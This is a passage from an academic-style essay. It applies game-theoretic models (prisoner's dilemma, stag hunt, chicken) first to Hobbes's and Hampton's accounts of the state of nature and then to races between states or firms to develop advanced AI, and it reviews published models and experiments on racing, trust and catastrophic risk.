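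Choosing the ruler, Z, is harder. Everyone would most like to rule, but would rather have someone else rule than nobody. People could compensate the losers with later favours, bargain, or keep voting until one candidate wins a majority. Zenzinger objects that all of these methods need people who look ahead. A shortsighted person will not give up the chance to rule today for a favour next year, and will probably keep voting for himself. The ruler also needs police, and each person would rather leave that dangerous work to others. Zenzinger concludes that prudent people would have to set up the state by themselves and force the shortsighted to join.

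He thinks this creates a dilemma for Hampton. If there are enough prudent people to control the shortsighted, there are probably enough to cooperate without a ruler. If there are too few to cooperate, there are too few to control the rest. To support this, he calculates how many people must be prudent before a prudent person will cooperate. He assumes that her partner cooperates only if the partner is prudent and recognises her as prudent, and that mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her and mutual defection 1.

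| Chance that a partner recognises her as prudent | Prudent share needed, from Zenzinger's tables | Prudent share needed without double counting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 36% |

The last column corrects an error in Zenzinger's calculation. He adds the chance that a prudent person's partner is shortsighted to the chance that the partner fails to recognise her. This double-counts partners to whom both apply and gives some "probabilities" as high as 1.4. The correction helps his case, because the shortsighted must now be more than half the population before prudent people stop cooperating, at all three levels of recognition.

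However, his calculation leaves out *S*, the payoff that determined the result above. He supposes that a prudent person expects her partner to decide as she does, so he compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection and ignores how much she would lose if she were exploited. If that loss is large enough, the balance that Hampton needs does exist. When *S* is −100, a population can be at war even if only one person in five is shortsighted, and the other four could still overpower him if they acted together.

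Zenzinger has a better argument about recognition. He thinks prudent people could easily devise a test for shortsightedness, because the shortsighted would give themselves away by grabbing an immediate gain. Mo might test a stranger by first trading a few eggs. Suppose that people judge strangers correctly 70 percent of the time and that one person in five is shortsighted. Only about 10 percent of the strangers who look prudent to Mo are then shortsighted, which is within his limit of 14 percent. But a prudent stranger will judge Mo correctly only 70 percent of the time, so Mo can expect cooperation in about 63 percent of these dealings and should defect.

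This is the second fear in Hampton's summary, the fear of seeming shortsighted. If Mo had to worry only about the stranger's character, judgements that were right 61 percent of the time would be good enough for him to cooperate. Because he also has to worry about how the stranger sees him, they need to be right about 89 percent of the time.

Hampton admits that some neighbours who know each other well could cooperate. Plata Pineda quotes her as accepting that "a few people will establish patterns of cooperation", although the vast majority will not. In a letter to Haji, Richard Arneson described how this could lead to a state. The cooperating groups would prey on outsiders, and one group might conquer everyone. Otherwise, the continuing war would give people a strong motive to choose a ruler, and even the shortsighted would agree because submitting would benefit them in the very short term.

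Haji replies that people who can see this should also see the point of a defence pact against the next raid, which would leave little war to escape. But under a pact, Mo must risk his life today in return for Larry's help some other day, whereas a ruler with an army can punish him today.

Arneson's defence saves Hampton's account of how a state could arise, but it undermines one of her arguments against the rationality account. She had objected that if reason led people into war, it could not get them out. But if a strong group can make submission immediately beneficial, people who had reasoned well all along could also escape the war by submitting.

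### Whether anyone has to be foolish

Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes nowhere confines violence to encounters with fools. They are right about Hobbes but not quite fair to Hampton, whose prudent people also fight one another out of fear. Her model does need some shortsighted people in the population, or at least a widespread belief that they exist, and Hobbes's account of how the war begins does not mention such people.

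Schaefer and Sohn also object that the repeated game, like the stag hunt, has too many equilibria to show that war must come. Hampton can reply that the shortsighted narrow the possibilities. If the loss from betrayal is 100 and more than 14 percent of people always defect, constant defection is the only stable strategy of the two in Mo's table. Below that limit, both peace and war are possible, and Hampton would need another reason to expect war.

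Moehler agrees with Hampton that some people may misunderstand their situation and defect. But he disagrees with her about forward-looking people, who he thinks are in a stag hunt rather than any kind of prisoner's dilemma. In his view, they will not generally cooperate, even if they believe that others are forward-looking too, because they have no assurance that the others will cooperate.

Part of this disagreement is only about labels. In Mo's table, he does best to cooperate with a cooperator (30 against 14) and defect against a defector (10 against 9), which makes the game a stag hunt. Schaefer and Sohn make this point themselves, crediting Brian Skyrms with the observation that a prisoner's dilemma repeated without end becomes in essence an assurance game. Mo's required trust is 1/17, or about 6 percent, when being exploited brings him nothing, and 101/117, or about 86 percent, when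 it costs him 100.

Moehler and Hampton still disagree about why Mo would lack that much trust. If everyone is prudent and knows that everyone else is, it is not obvious why anyone would put the chance of cooperation below 86 percent, let alone below 6 percent. Moehler's game allows for this doubt but doesn't explain it, whereas the presence of shortsighted people would. Moehler could answer that even prudent people attack when they expect to be attacked, but that shows only that war among them could last, and Hampton wants to know how it would start.

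Schaefer and Sohn's trust-unravelling model is another reason for doubt. People in it care about money and, to varying degrees, about not ending up much richer or poorer than the other person. Those who care little about equality would rather take $3 by exploiting a cooperator than share $2 each. They want the extra dollar and have not miscalculated. In one example, about a sixth of the population is like this, so at most 83 percent will cooperate. Some of the others need a better chance than that of meeting a cooperator, so they defect too, which leaves about 63 percent. Even the people who care most about equality need at least 67 percent, so nobody cooperates. People can reason this through before they meet any defectors.

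An even smaller group of defectors can bring on war when some people need to be almost certain that their partners will cooperate. The first few defectors lead these people to defect, which leads those who needed slightly less certainty to defect, and so on. This doesn't happen if every prudent person is exactly like Mo, because they all keep cooperating until defectors reach 14 percent. Schaefer and Sohn admit that the spread of defection can also stop partway, leaving some people cooperating, if the population is altruistic enough.

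These models give Hampton some support, because they still need someone who defects no matter what. Schaefer and Sohn report that in most versions of a 2006 computer simulation by Peter Vanderschraaf, a very small share of aggressors tended to draw everyone into war, but without any aggressors there was no war. In their own model, the unravelling is the same whatever makes the first people defect. Hampton could therefore replace the people who want the extra dollar with shortsighted people and get the same result. But greed or pride could start the war just as well, and it would spread mostly because people are uncertain about each other.

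### When defecting is no mistake

A discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round, and in a war that chance is large. Suppose someone values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, and has a 50 percent chance of living to collect it. The effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is just below the 0.5 that cooperation requires. This person is patient and has made no mistake, but defects as a shortsighted person would. Someone equally patient would need about a 53 percent chance of surviving each round for cooperation to be worthwhile.

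Hobbes makes a similar point about farming. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says there is no place for industry in the state of nature "because the fruit thereof is uncertain". A farmer there may know exactly what a harvest is worth and still plant nothing, because he cannot count on getting one. Likewise, people who think future dealings with a partner are too remote to matter may have judged their chances correctly.

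Shortsightedness may then be an effect of the war rather than its cause. In peacetime, with a 99 percent chance of surviving each round, the same patient person has an effective discount factor of about 0.94 and good reason to cooperate. If war breaks out for any reason, people's chances of survival fall, defecting becomes the better choice, and the resulting fighting keeps their chances low. Someone who arrived during the war would see people grabbing whatever they could and might easily conclude that poor foresight had started the war.

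Hampton could reply that danger also makes allies more valuable. Larry and Mo have a pact because there are bandits. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of surviving a round with a faithful ally and a 50 percent chance without one. With the same patience of 0.95, keeping the pact is worth about 21 and breaking it about 6. Breaking it would be a serious mistake, much as Hobbes told the Foole. The argument from danger works against Hampton only when keeping faith with a partner adds little to one's safety.

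She could also say that something has to create the danger in the first place. People who are not yet at war have good prospects of survival, so rational discounting cannot explain the first attacks, but a truly shortsighted minority might. This is her best reply, though it gives shortsightedness a smaller part than she did, since it would start the war but not keep it going. By the true-belief test, what happens after that depends on the source of the danger. If people are in danger only from each other, they would all be safer if they all stopped, and the problem is one of trust. If the danger would remain even after everyone stopped, and allies could do little about it, people would go on fighting even if all their beliefs were true.

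## Models of an AI race with true and false beliefs

In an AI race, much of the danger would disappear if everyone stopped, because a system that nobody builds cannot escape. Each builder is in danger from its own system as well as its rival's. A small two-party model shows how these facts affect the choice to race, and what happens when the parties are wrong about the danger or about each other.

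### Two builders and one catastrophe

Two parties, A and B, which could be states or companies, each decide whether to build an advanced AI or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one builds, it wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's system escapes control with probability *q*, the catastrophe probability, and then both parties get *D*. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. In this model, only the first system matters, because its owner could stop any later one. A second builder therefore lowers the other party's chance of winning but does not make a catastrophe more likely.

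A can expect (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* from building alone and (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD* from pausing alone. If both build, A can expect (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *qD*. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90:

| | A's payoff when *q* is 5% | A's payoff when *q* is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| A pauses alone | −14 | −26 |

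At 5 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by building, whether B builds or pauses, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. At 20 percent, it becomes a stag hunt. A should pause if B pauses, but should still build if B builds, since −18 is better than −26.

The change comes where building alone is worth the same as a joint pause. If |*D*| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign, this happens when (1 − *q*)*W* = *q*|*D*|. Solving for *q* gives the crossover probability:

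*q* = *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

The crossover here is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. It depends only on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If the two are equally large, the crossover is 50 percent, and if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1 percent. Two governments could therefore agree about *q* and still be in different games. A ruler who hoped that advanced AI would cure ageing in time to save him might put *W* very high. That would not be an error under the true-belief test, which leaves the payoffs as they are.

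*L* does not appear in the formula, so the fear of losing, however strong, cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but a stronger fear does raise the required trust. At 20 percent, A gains 8 by building rather than pausing if B builds, and loses 10 by building if B pauses. If *p* is the chance that B will pause, the expected gain and loss are equal when 10*p* = 8(1 − *p*), so the required trust is 8/18, or about 44 percent. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, the required trust would be about 62 percent.

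A needs less confidence in B's restraint as the danger rises. With the original payoffs, A has to be certain when *q* is at the crossover, but needs only 63 percent confidence when *q* is 15 percent and 26 percent when *q* is 30 percent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that both systems get finished and each has an independent 20 percent chance of escaping. If both build, the chance of catastrophe is 36 percent and A's expected payoff is −32.4, compared with −26 if A stays out. Pausing is now best for A whatever B does. With these payoffs, that is true for any *q* above about 11 percent, which almost eliminates the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh's model likewise has a high-risk range in which only pacing is stable.

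### Three races that look alike

Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people may work at top speed and say they are racing even if speed is not good for them. Suppose that *q* really is 20 percent and both parties build. Each can expect −18, and their behaviour would look the same under any of the following explanations.

Both parties may underestimate the danger. If they think *q* is 5 percent, they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would build even if sure the other would pause. If only A learns the truth, both still build, because A can work out that B will build regardless, and building is still A's better reply. If both learn the truth, and each knows that the other has learned it, they are in a stag hunt and can stop if each is at least 44 percent confident that the other will.

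In another kind of race, both parties know that *q* is 20 percent, but each wrongly thinks the other puts it at 5 percent. Each then expects the other to build no matter what, and builds too. Neither is wrong about AI, and both would prefer to stop. Each would have to learn that the other also puts *q* at 20 percent. Telling them more about the danger would not help, because they already know about it.

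This can happen even if neither is sure the other is ignorant. If A sees a 40 percent chance that B has understood the danger, A should build even if an informed B would certainly pause, because 40 percent is below the 44 percent chance of B pausing that A needs. If A puts the chance that B has understood at 60 percent, A should pause only if an informed B would pause at least 74 percent of the time. B has to make the same calculation about A. Hampton's prudent people have the same difficulty with neighbours who may be shortsighted, though here the rival may only be badly informed.

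The parties may also race even if all their beliefs are true. Suppose each knows the danger, and knows that the other knows it, but sees only a 30 percent chance that the other will pause. Pausing then has an expected value of −18.2 and building −15.6, so both build and confirm each other's doubts. Since neither has a mistaken belief to correct, they need some assurance about what the other will do.

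Giving the parties true beliefs does not change this last race. In the other two, it removes an error that had made a joint pause impossible, but the parties could still keep racing out of distrust. As with Hobbes's war, error alone explains those races only if prudent parties who recognise each other would make peace.

A treaty that let inspectors check a pause, but under which nobody could punish violations, would help to distinguish these cases. Parties that know *q* is 20 percent would keep the treaty if they trusted the inspectors. A party that thinks *q* is 5 percent would sign it and break it, because it expects a payoff of 5 from building alone. That party would still welcome a treaty with penalties large enough to bind both sides, since it prefers a joint pause to a race. Support for an enforced treaty is therefore little evidence of how dangerous a government thinks AI is.

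Overconfidence about strength can remove even that support. Suppose *q* is 2 percent and each party believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects about 2 from the race, more than the 0 it would get from a joint pause, so both reject the treaty. They cannot both be right about their chances. At even odds, each would expect −1.8, and both would prefer the treaty. True beliefs would not stop this race, because at 2 percent it is a prisoner's dilemma, but they would give both parties a reason to want an enforcer. Hobbes's vain man may likewise see no need for a sovereign because he thinks he will win.

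Correct beliefs could even start a race, if *q* is really 5 percent and both parties are pausing because they think it is 20.

### Where published models put the threshold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, do not give their two countries the option of stopping. One of the countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Let *x* be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against an accelerating rival. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

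(0.5 − *x*) × (value of first place − value of second place) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger.

The left-hand side is the edge a country gets from being the only one to accelerate. If first place is worth 100, second place 40, and *x* is 0.2, the edge is 0.3 × 60, or 18. With a cost of 13, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, they are in a stag hunt, and the required trust is the edge divided by the cost, or 60 percent.

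Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Suppose the countries agree to the baseline pace and enforce it with the grim rule. A country that accelerates has its edge for only one round, but the extra danger remains until AGI arrives. Ignoring what the countries earn before then, restraint can last if the loss from that danger is greater than the edge multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the next round. With the edge of 18 and loss of 13 that made a single round a prisoner's dilemma, that chance has to be below about 72 percent.

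A false belief about timing could therefore cause a race. A government that thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the next round will decide everything should accelerate, while one that puts the chance at 10 percent should not. If the lower figure is correct, the first government has wrongly treated the present contest as the only one. The agreement also works only if each country can see when the other accelerates. Abraham and colleagues stress that threats of punishment are useless without this.

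The model gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks and benefits. That shared view could be wrong, but the model cannot represent two countries that misread each other. The paper lists differing perceptions as a topic for later work.

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses works with maximum safety and may still win. If both states race, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, an estimate based on surveys of experts. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control against it. For equally strong states in a winner-take-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm is below the first threshold, both states race. If it is between the two, each will pause if the other does. If it is above the second,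 each will pause even if the other races.

This last range gives a clear case of a race that rests on error. If the true cost were 12 and both governments thought it was 1, they would race. Learning the true cost would lead both to stop, even without trusting each other. Pausing makes sense there even if the rival carries on, because the state that pauses keeps about an 18 percent chance of winning, and there is no catastrophe if it wins. Pausing alone therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent.

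Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also favours restraint, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Doubling the model's measure of that uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. At a cost of 1, two governments might therefore race only because they were too sure that the technology would work.

A large gap between the states can leave one of them racing alone, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the leader would win 90 percent of the time at equal effort, it will pause whatever its rival does once the cost reaches about 1. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those two costs, only the laggard needs a reason to stop.

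Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is extremely dangerous if the beliefs of people who want the United States to race are true. These people believe that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. A nuclear-armed rival that saw defeat coming might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also expects conflict, with the United States and China sabotaging each other when sabotage is an option, although both economies would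 grow fastest if they cooperated.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, but their payoff table does not quite show one. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a state that cooperates alone gets 2 and a state that defects alone gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperation is best whatever the other state does, which contradicts their description. They have probably swapped the last two figures. If cooperating alone gives 0 and defecting alone gives 2, the game is a stag hunt with a required trust of only one in nine, meaning that a state does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance of the other cooperating is higher than that.

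They also describe a state that would race. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the state does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it takes the smaller risk and builds. It would stop if the 20 percent chance fell below 10 percent. Whether the state is making a mistake therefore depends on how its restraint would affect China's choice. Treating defeat as equal to extinction also greatly raises the required trust. In the worked example, if losing were worth −90, the required trust at a *q* of 20 percent would rise from 44 to 80 percent.

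### Whether a selfish state should race

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the stronger claim in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They then argue that two of these figures are too high.

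They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers it brings. Solving alignment would address only one of these, a takeover by a misaligned system. A rival could still go to war to prevent AGI, whoever controls it could misuse it, a series of smaller disruptions could bring societies down, and people could gradually hand over power to machines that do what they are told. A race would also weaken safety research, much of which tests whether a system is dangerous. Such tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails them.

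They also reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination. The winner might need a long lead, and rivals could shorten it by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

These payoffs don't yet support their conclusion. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. A selfish state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to argue that cooperation has further benefits. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the race would be a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

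They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no real rival is like that. A state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while holding back makes the rival less likely to race. The state can reduce that likelihood further with deterrence or offers of cooperation.

Their point about safety research also raises the possibility that racing makes a system more dangerous. Suppose that *q* is 20 percent when both parties build in a hurry, but only 5 percent when one builds alone and can take its time. In the worked example, A then gets 5 from building alone and 0 from a joint pause, so A should build if B pauses. But if B builds, A gets −18 from building and −14 from pausing, so A should pause. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, but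 would rather swerve than crash.

In a game of chicken, if both parties build because each expects the other to give way, both are mistaken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but this is partly because the cost in their model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. So a party that is sure its rival will race does not always have reason to race too.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

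In the stag hunts above, a worse catastrophe is an argument for restraint. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. In Tan's model, the player who deploys AGI first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, in which case the leader of a winner-takes-all race gets a prize *V* and the follower gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose |*D*|.

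The leader can expect *πV* − (1 − *π*)|*D*| − *I*, and the follower −(1 − *π*)|*D*|. The catastrophe term is in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them, and leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)|*D*|)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy although they expect to lose by it. With a safety probability *π* of 0.8, a catastrophe |*D*| of 90 and a cost *I* of 2, the region runs from *V* = 2.5 to *V* = 25.

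In the worked example, the catastrophe cancels out of A's decision only if B would build when A holds back. When *q* is 20 percent, A can expect −10 from building alone and −26 from letting B build alone. Both figures include −18 for the catastrophe, so building would still be better by 16 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad. But if B also holds back, there is no catastrophe and A gets 0.

Let *r* be the chance that B builds if A holds back. Holding back is then worth −26*r*, and A should build only if *r* is above 10/26, or about 38 percent. The required trust that B will hold back is therefore 62 percent, up from 44 earlier because whoever moves first is now certain to win. The catastrophe lowers the value of building by *q*|*D*| and the value of holding back by *rq*|*D*|. It therefore lowers the value of building by (1 − *r*)*q*|*D*| more, a difference that is zero only if B is certain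 to build.

Even a small doubt about this can change A's best choice. Suppose *r* is 90 percent. If a catastrophe is worth −90, building is worth −10 and holding back −23.4, so A should build. If a catastrophe is worth −900, building is worth −172 and holding back −169.2, so A should hold back.

Tan contrasts this model with that of Abraham and colleagues, whose countries choose before the race begins. Tan's players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given. But a race that has begun could be any of the three described earlier, and *r* is different in each. If B sees A pause and thinks *q* is 5 percent, B will build, because it expects 5 from building. If B knows that *q* is 20 percent and expects the pause to last, B will pause too. Tan's assumption is therefore reasonable for a rival that underestimates the danger, or that thinks the pause is temporary or a trick, but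 much less reasonable for one that knows the danger and can verify the pause.

Tan's discussion of monitoring supports this. Tan expects that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would stop worrying about being overtaken and ask whether deployment is worth the risk. But Tan expects this calm to end once deployment is close, when a laggard that sees it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system.

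Monitoring also reduces the harm from misplaced trust. Suppose a party that pauses alone notices the other's cheating and rejoins the race in time to have a 40 percent chance of winning. At a *q* of 20 percent, pausing alone is then worth −19.6 instead of −26, and cheating is worth −16.4 instead of −10. The required trust falls from 44 percent to about 9 percent, and the crossover falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. The race at a *q* of 5 percent changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. These results depend on the party having time to catch up, so a pause is safer to try early in a race than near the end.

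According to Tan, the cancellation holds however patient the players are, because a player compares leading with following at the same moment. If that were right, the shortsightedness account would not apply to AI, since even the most far-sighted developer would deploy. But this too holds only if the rival is certain to build. If the rival might return restraint, a player has to weigh today's advantage against later rounds, and patience matters again, as in any repeated game.

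Tan also claims, correctly, that a larger catastrophe widens the suicide region, although Tan's formula for the width has its sign reversed. If the catastrophe grows from 90 to 900, the region's upper limit rises from 25 to 227.5, while its lower limit stays at 2.5. Players deploy at any prize above the lower limit, so the larger catastrophe turns some worthwhile deployments into losing ones but doesn't add any. For a prize of 100, the leader deploys in both cases, expecting 60 when the catastrophe is 90 and −102 when it is 900.

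A larger catastrophe encourages deployment if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the supposed difference in risk. If A puts its own risk at 20 percent and B's at 30, the premium is 9 for a catastrophe of 90 and 90 for a catastrophe of 900. Both players may believe their own system is safer, but at most one can be right. In the worked example, A's belief raises the trust A needs from 62 to 71 percent. Correcting that belief would remove the premium, but the players would still have their other reasons for going first.

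Additional rivals make trust harder because all of them have to hold back. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them will is 64 percent with two rivals and 51 percent with three. A developer that needs this chance to be at least 62 percent should therefore wait when it has two rivals and build when it has three. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar turning point in a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market is above a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

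*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that knowing about the danger might also make people less patient. In its model, people discount the future only because they or humanity might not be there to enjoy it. A selfish person's discount factor is (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), where *m* is the yearly chance of their own death and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. For a family of constant size that cares equally about its descendants, the factor is 1 − *M*, because children make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. Someone who comes to believe that *M* is 2 percent will value a benefit thirty years away at about 55 percent of what it would otherwise be worth.

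This calculation depends on the risk people believe in, whether or not they are right. A government that had underestimated the danger could therefore become less patient when it learned the truth, and less willing to give up an advantage today for the sake of later cooperation. But in these equations, nothing anyone does changes the risk. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will reduce it, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI. A government would have much more reason to believe a pause would reduce the risk if it expected its rivals to join than if it expected them to keep building.

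## What experiments show about risk, rivals and the time horizon

A government may race only because it underestimates the danger of AI. Researchers can rule out this mistake in an experiment by telling participants the exact risk, and then see whether they race anyway.

### A race with known odds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online volunteers, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100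 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. The instructions explained the rule, and the screen showed participants their current risk in every round.

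Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. So participants responded a little to the risk, but not to the difference between 60 and 90 percent.

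The researchers then explored the data for other patterns and found that the rival's last choice was the best predictor of a participant's next choice. If a participant who has just played Safe would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival also played Safe, that rises to about 65 percent after the rival played Unsafe, according to the main analysis. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, the figure is about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of what looks like a reaction to the rival may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

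The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose it again.

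All the participants had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. People working alone might also have taken the extra points.

### When Unsafe play paid

Participants who chose Unsafe had not underestimated the risk, but they could still have misjudged what to do about it. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the following expected totals, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

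| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe, at any maximum risk | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, maximum risk 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe even do better than two who both choose Safe. So if anyone in this group made a mistake, it was the people who kept to Safe.

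At 60 percent, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt. Always playing Safe earns about 10 points more than the alternative against a Safe rival and about 22 points less against an Unsafe one, so a player should be at least 68 percent confident that the rival will play Safe before doing the same. Participants in this group chose Safe only 44 percent of the time. Someone who expected that could reasonably have played Unsafe, even though both players would have earned about twice as much if they had both stayed Safe.

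At 90 percent, the required trust falls to 3 percent, so playing Unsafe throughout is a mistake for almost anyone, though playing it occasionally may not be. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win and carries only a 10 percent risk. Making that choice yields an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

This advantage disappears if the rival responds. If the rival copies the one Unsafe choice and both then return to Safe, they tie and each can expect 54 points. If both keep copying the other's last move, they take turns playing Unsafe. After nine rounds, the player who started has played Unsafe five times and the other four. The starter wins but has a 50 percent chance of losing everything, and can expect about 57 points. The other gets about 13. Both would have done better by staying Safe, although neither was wrong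 about the danger.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the model favours a strategy they call Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. If players respond strongly to differences in earnings, Unsafe play almost disappears. But in the version that best fits the data, players barely respond to earnings. When they compare their own strategy with one that earns 50 points more, they switch to it only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the Unsafe play to the dynamics of competition, but players who respond this weakly to earnings are hard to tell from people choosing almost at random.

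A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, and falling behind could even protect a player. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, someone facing a rival who always plays Unsafe does best to play Safe once and Unsafe from then on. This player stays half a step behind, runs no risk and collects about 17 points, compared with 7 for matching the rival from the start. Falling behind in an AI race would not protect a company if the leader lost control of its system. The experiment had no shared catastrophe and told participants the odds, so it cannot test whether people race because they underestimate the risk of one.

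### Opening with cooperation

People can also be wrong about what their rival wants. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous used surveys of political elites to suggest that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each believes the other would rather arm alone.

In an experiment published under the same title, Plous (1987) had some people play a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, and varied how their opponent behaved. Under the Status Quo strategy, the opponent only matched the subject's moves. Under Disarmament Initiatives, the opponent began by cooperating unconditionally and later switched to matching. Status Quo kept people competing in both games, while Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's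 dilemma.

This design helps to distinguish rivalry caused by mistaken beliefs from rivalry caused by incentives, which can look the same until one side makes a peaceful move. A peaceful move gives nobody a reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in a perceptual dilemma it is evidence against the belief that makes people defect.

In Moehler's stag hunt, cooperating requires trust of two thirds. Suppose a player sees only a 40 percent chance that the opponent is peaceful, and that a peaceful opponent would open with cooperation 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one 20 percent of the time. After a cooperative opening, the player should raise the estimate to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75 percent. That is enough trust to cooperate if a peaceful opponent can be relied on to keep cooperating. An opponent who only answers hostility with hostility provides no such evidence, because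 both frightened and aggressive opponents would do that.

People who meet a matching opponent repeatedly have a reason to cooperate in either game, so the prisoner's dilemma in this experiment was not purely structural. The perceptual dilemma also makes mutual cooperation more attractive, which could explain some of the difference. But that wasn't enough by itself to produce cooperation, because people in the perceptual dilemma kept competing when their opponent only matched them.

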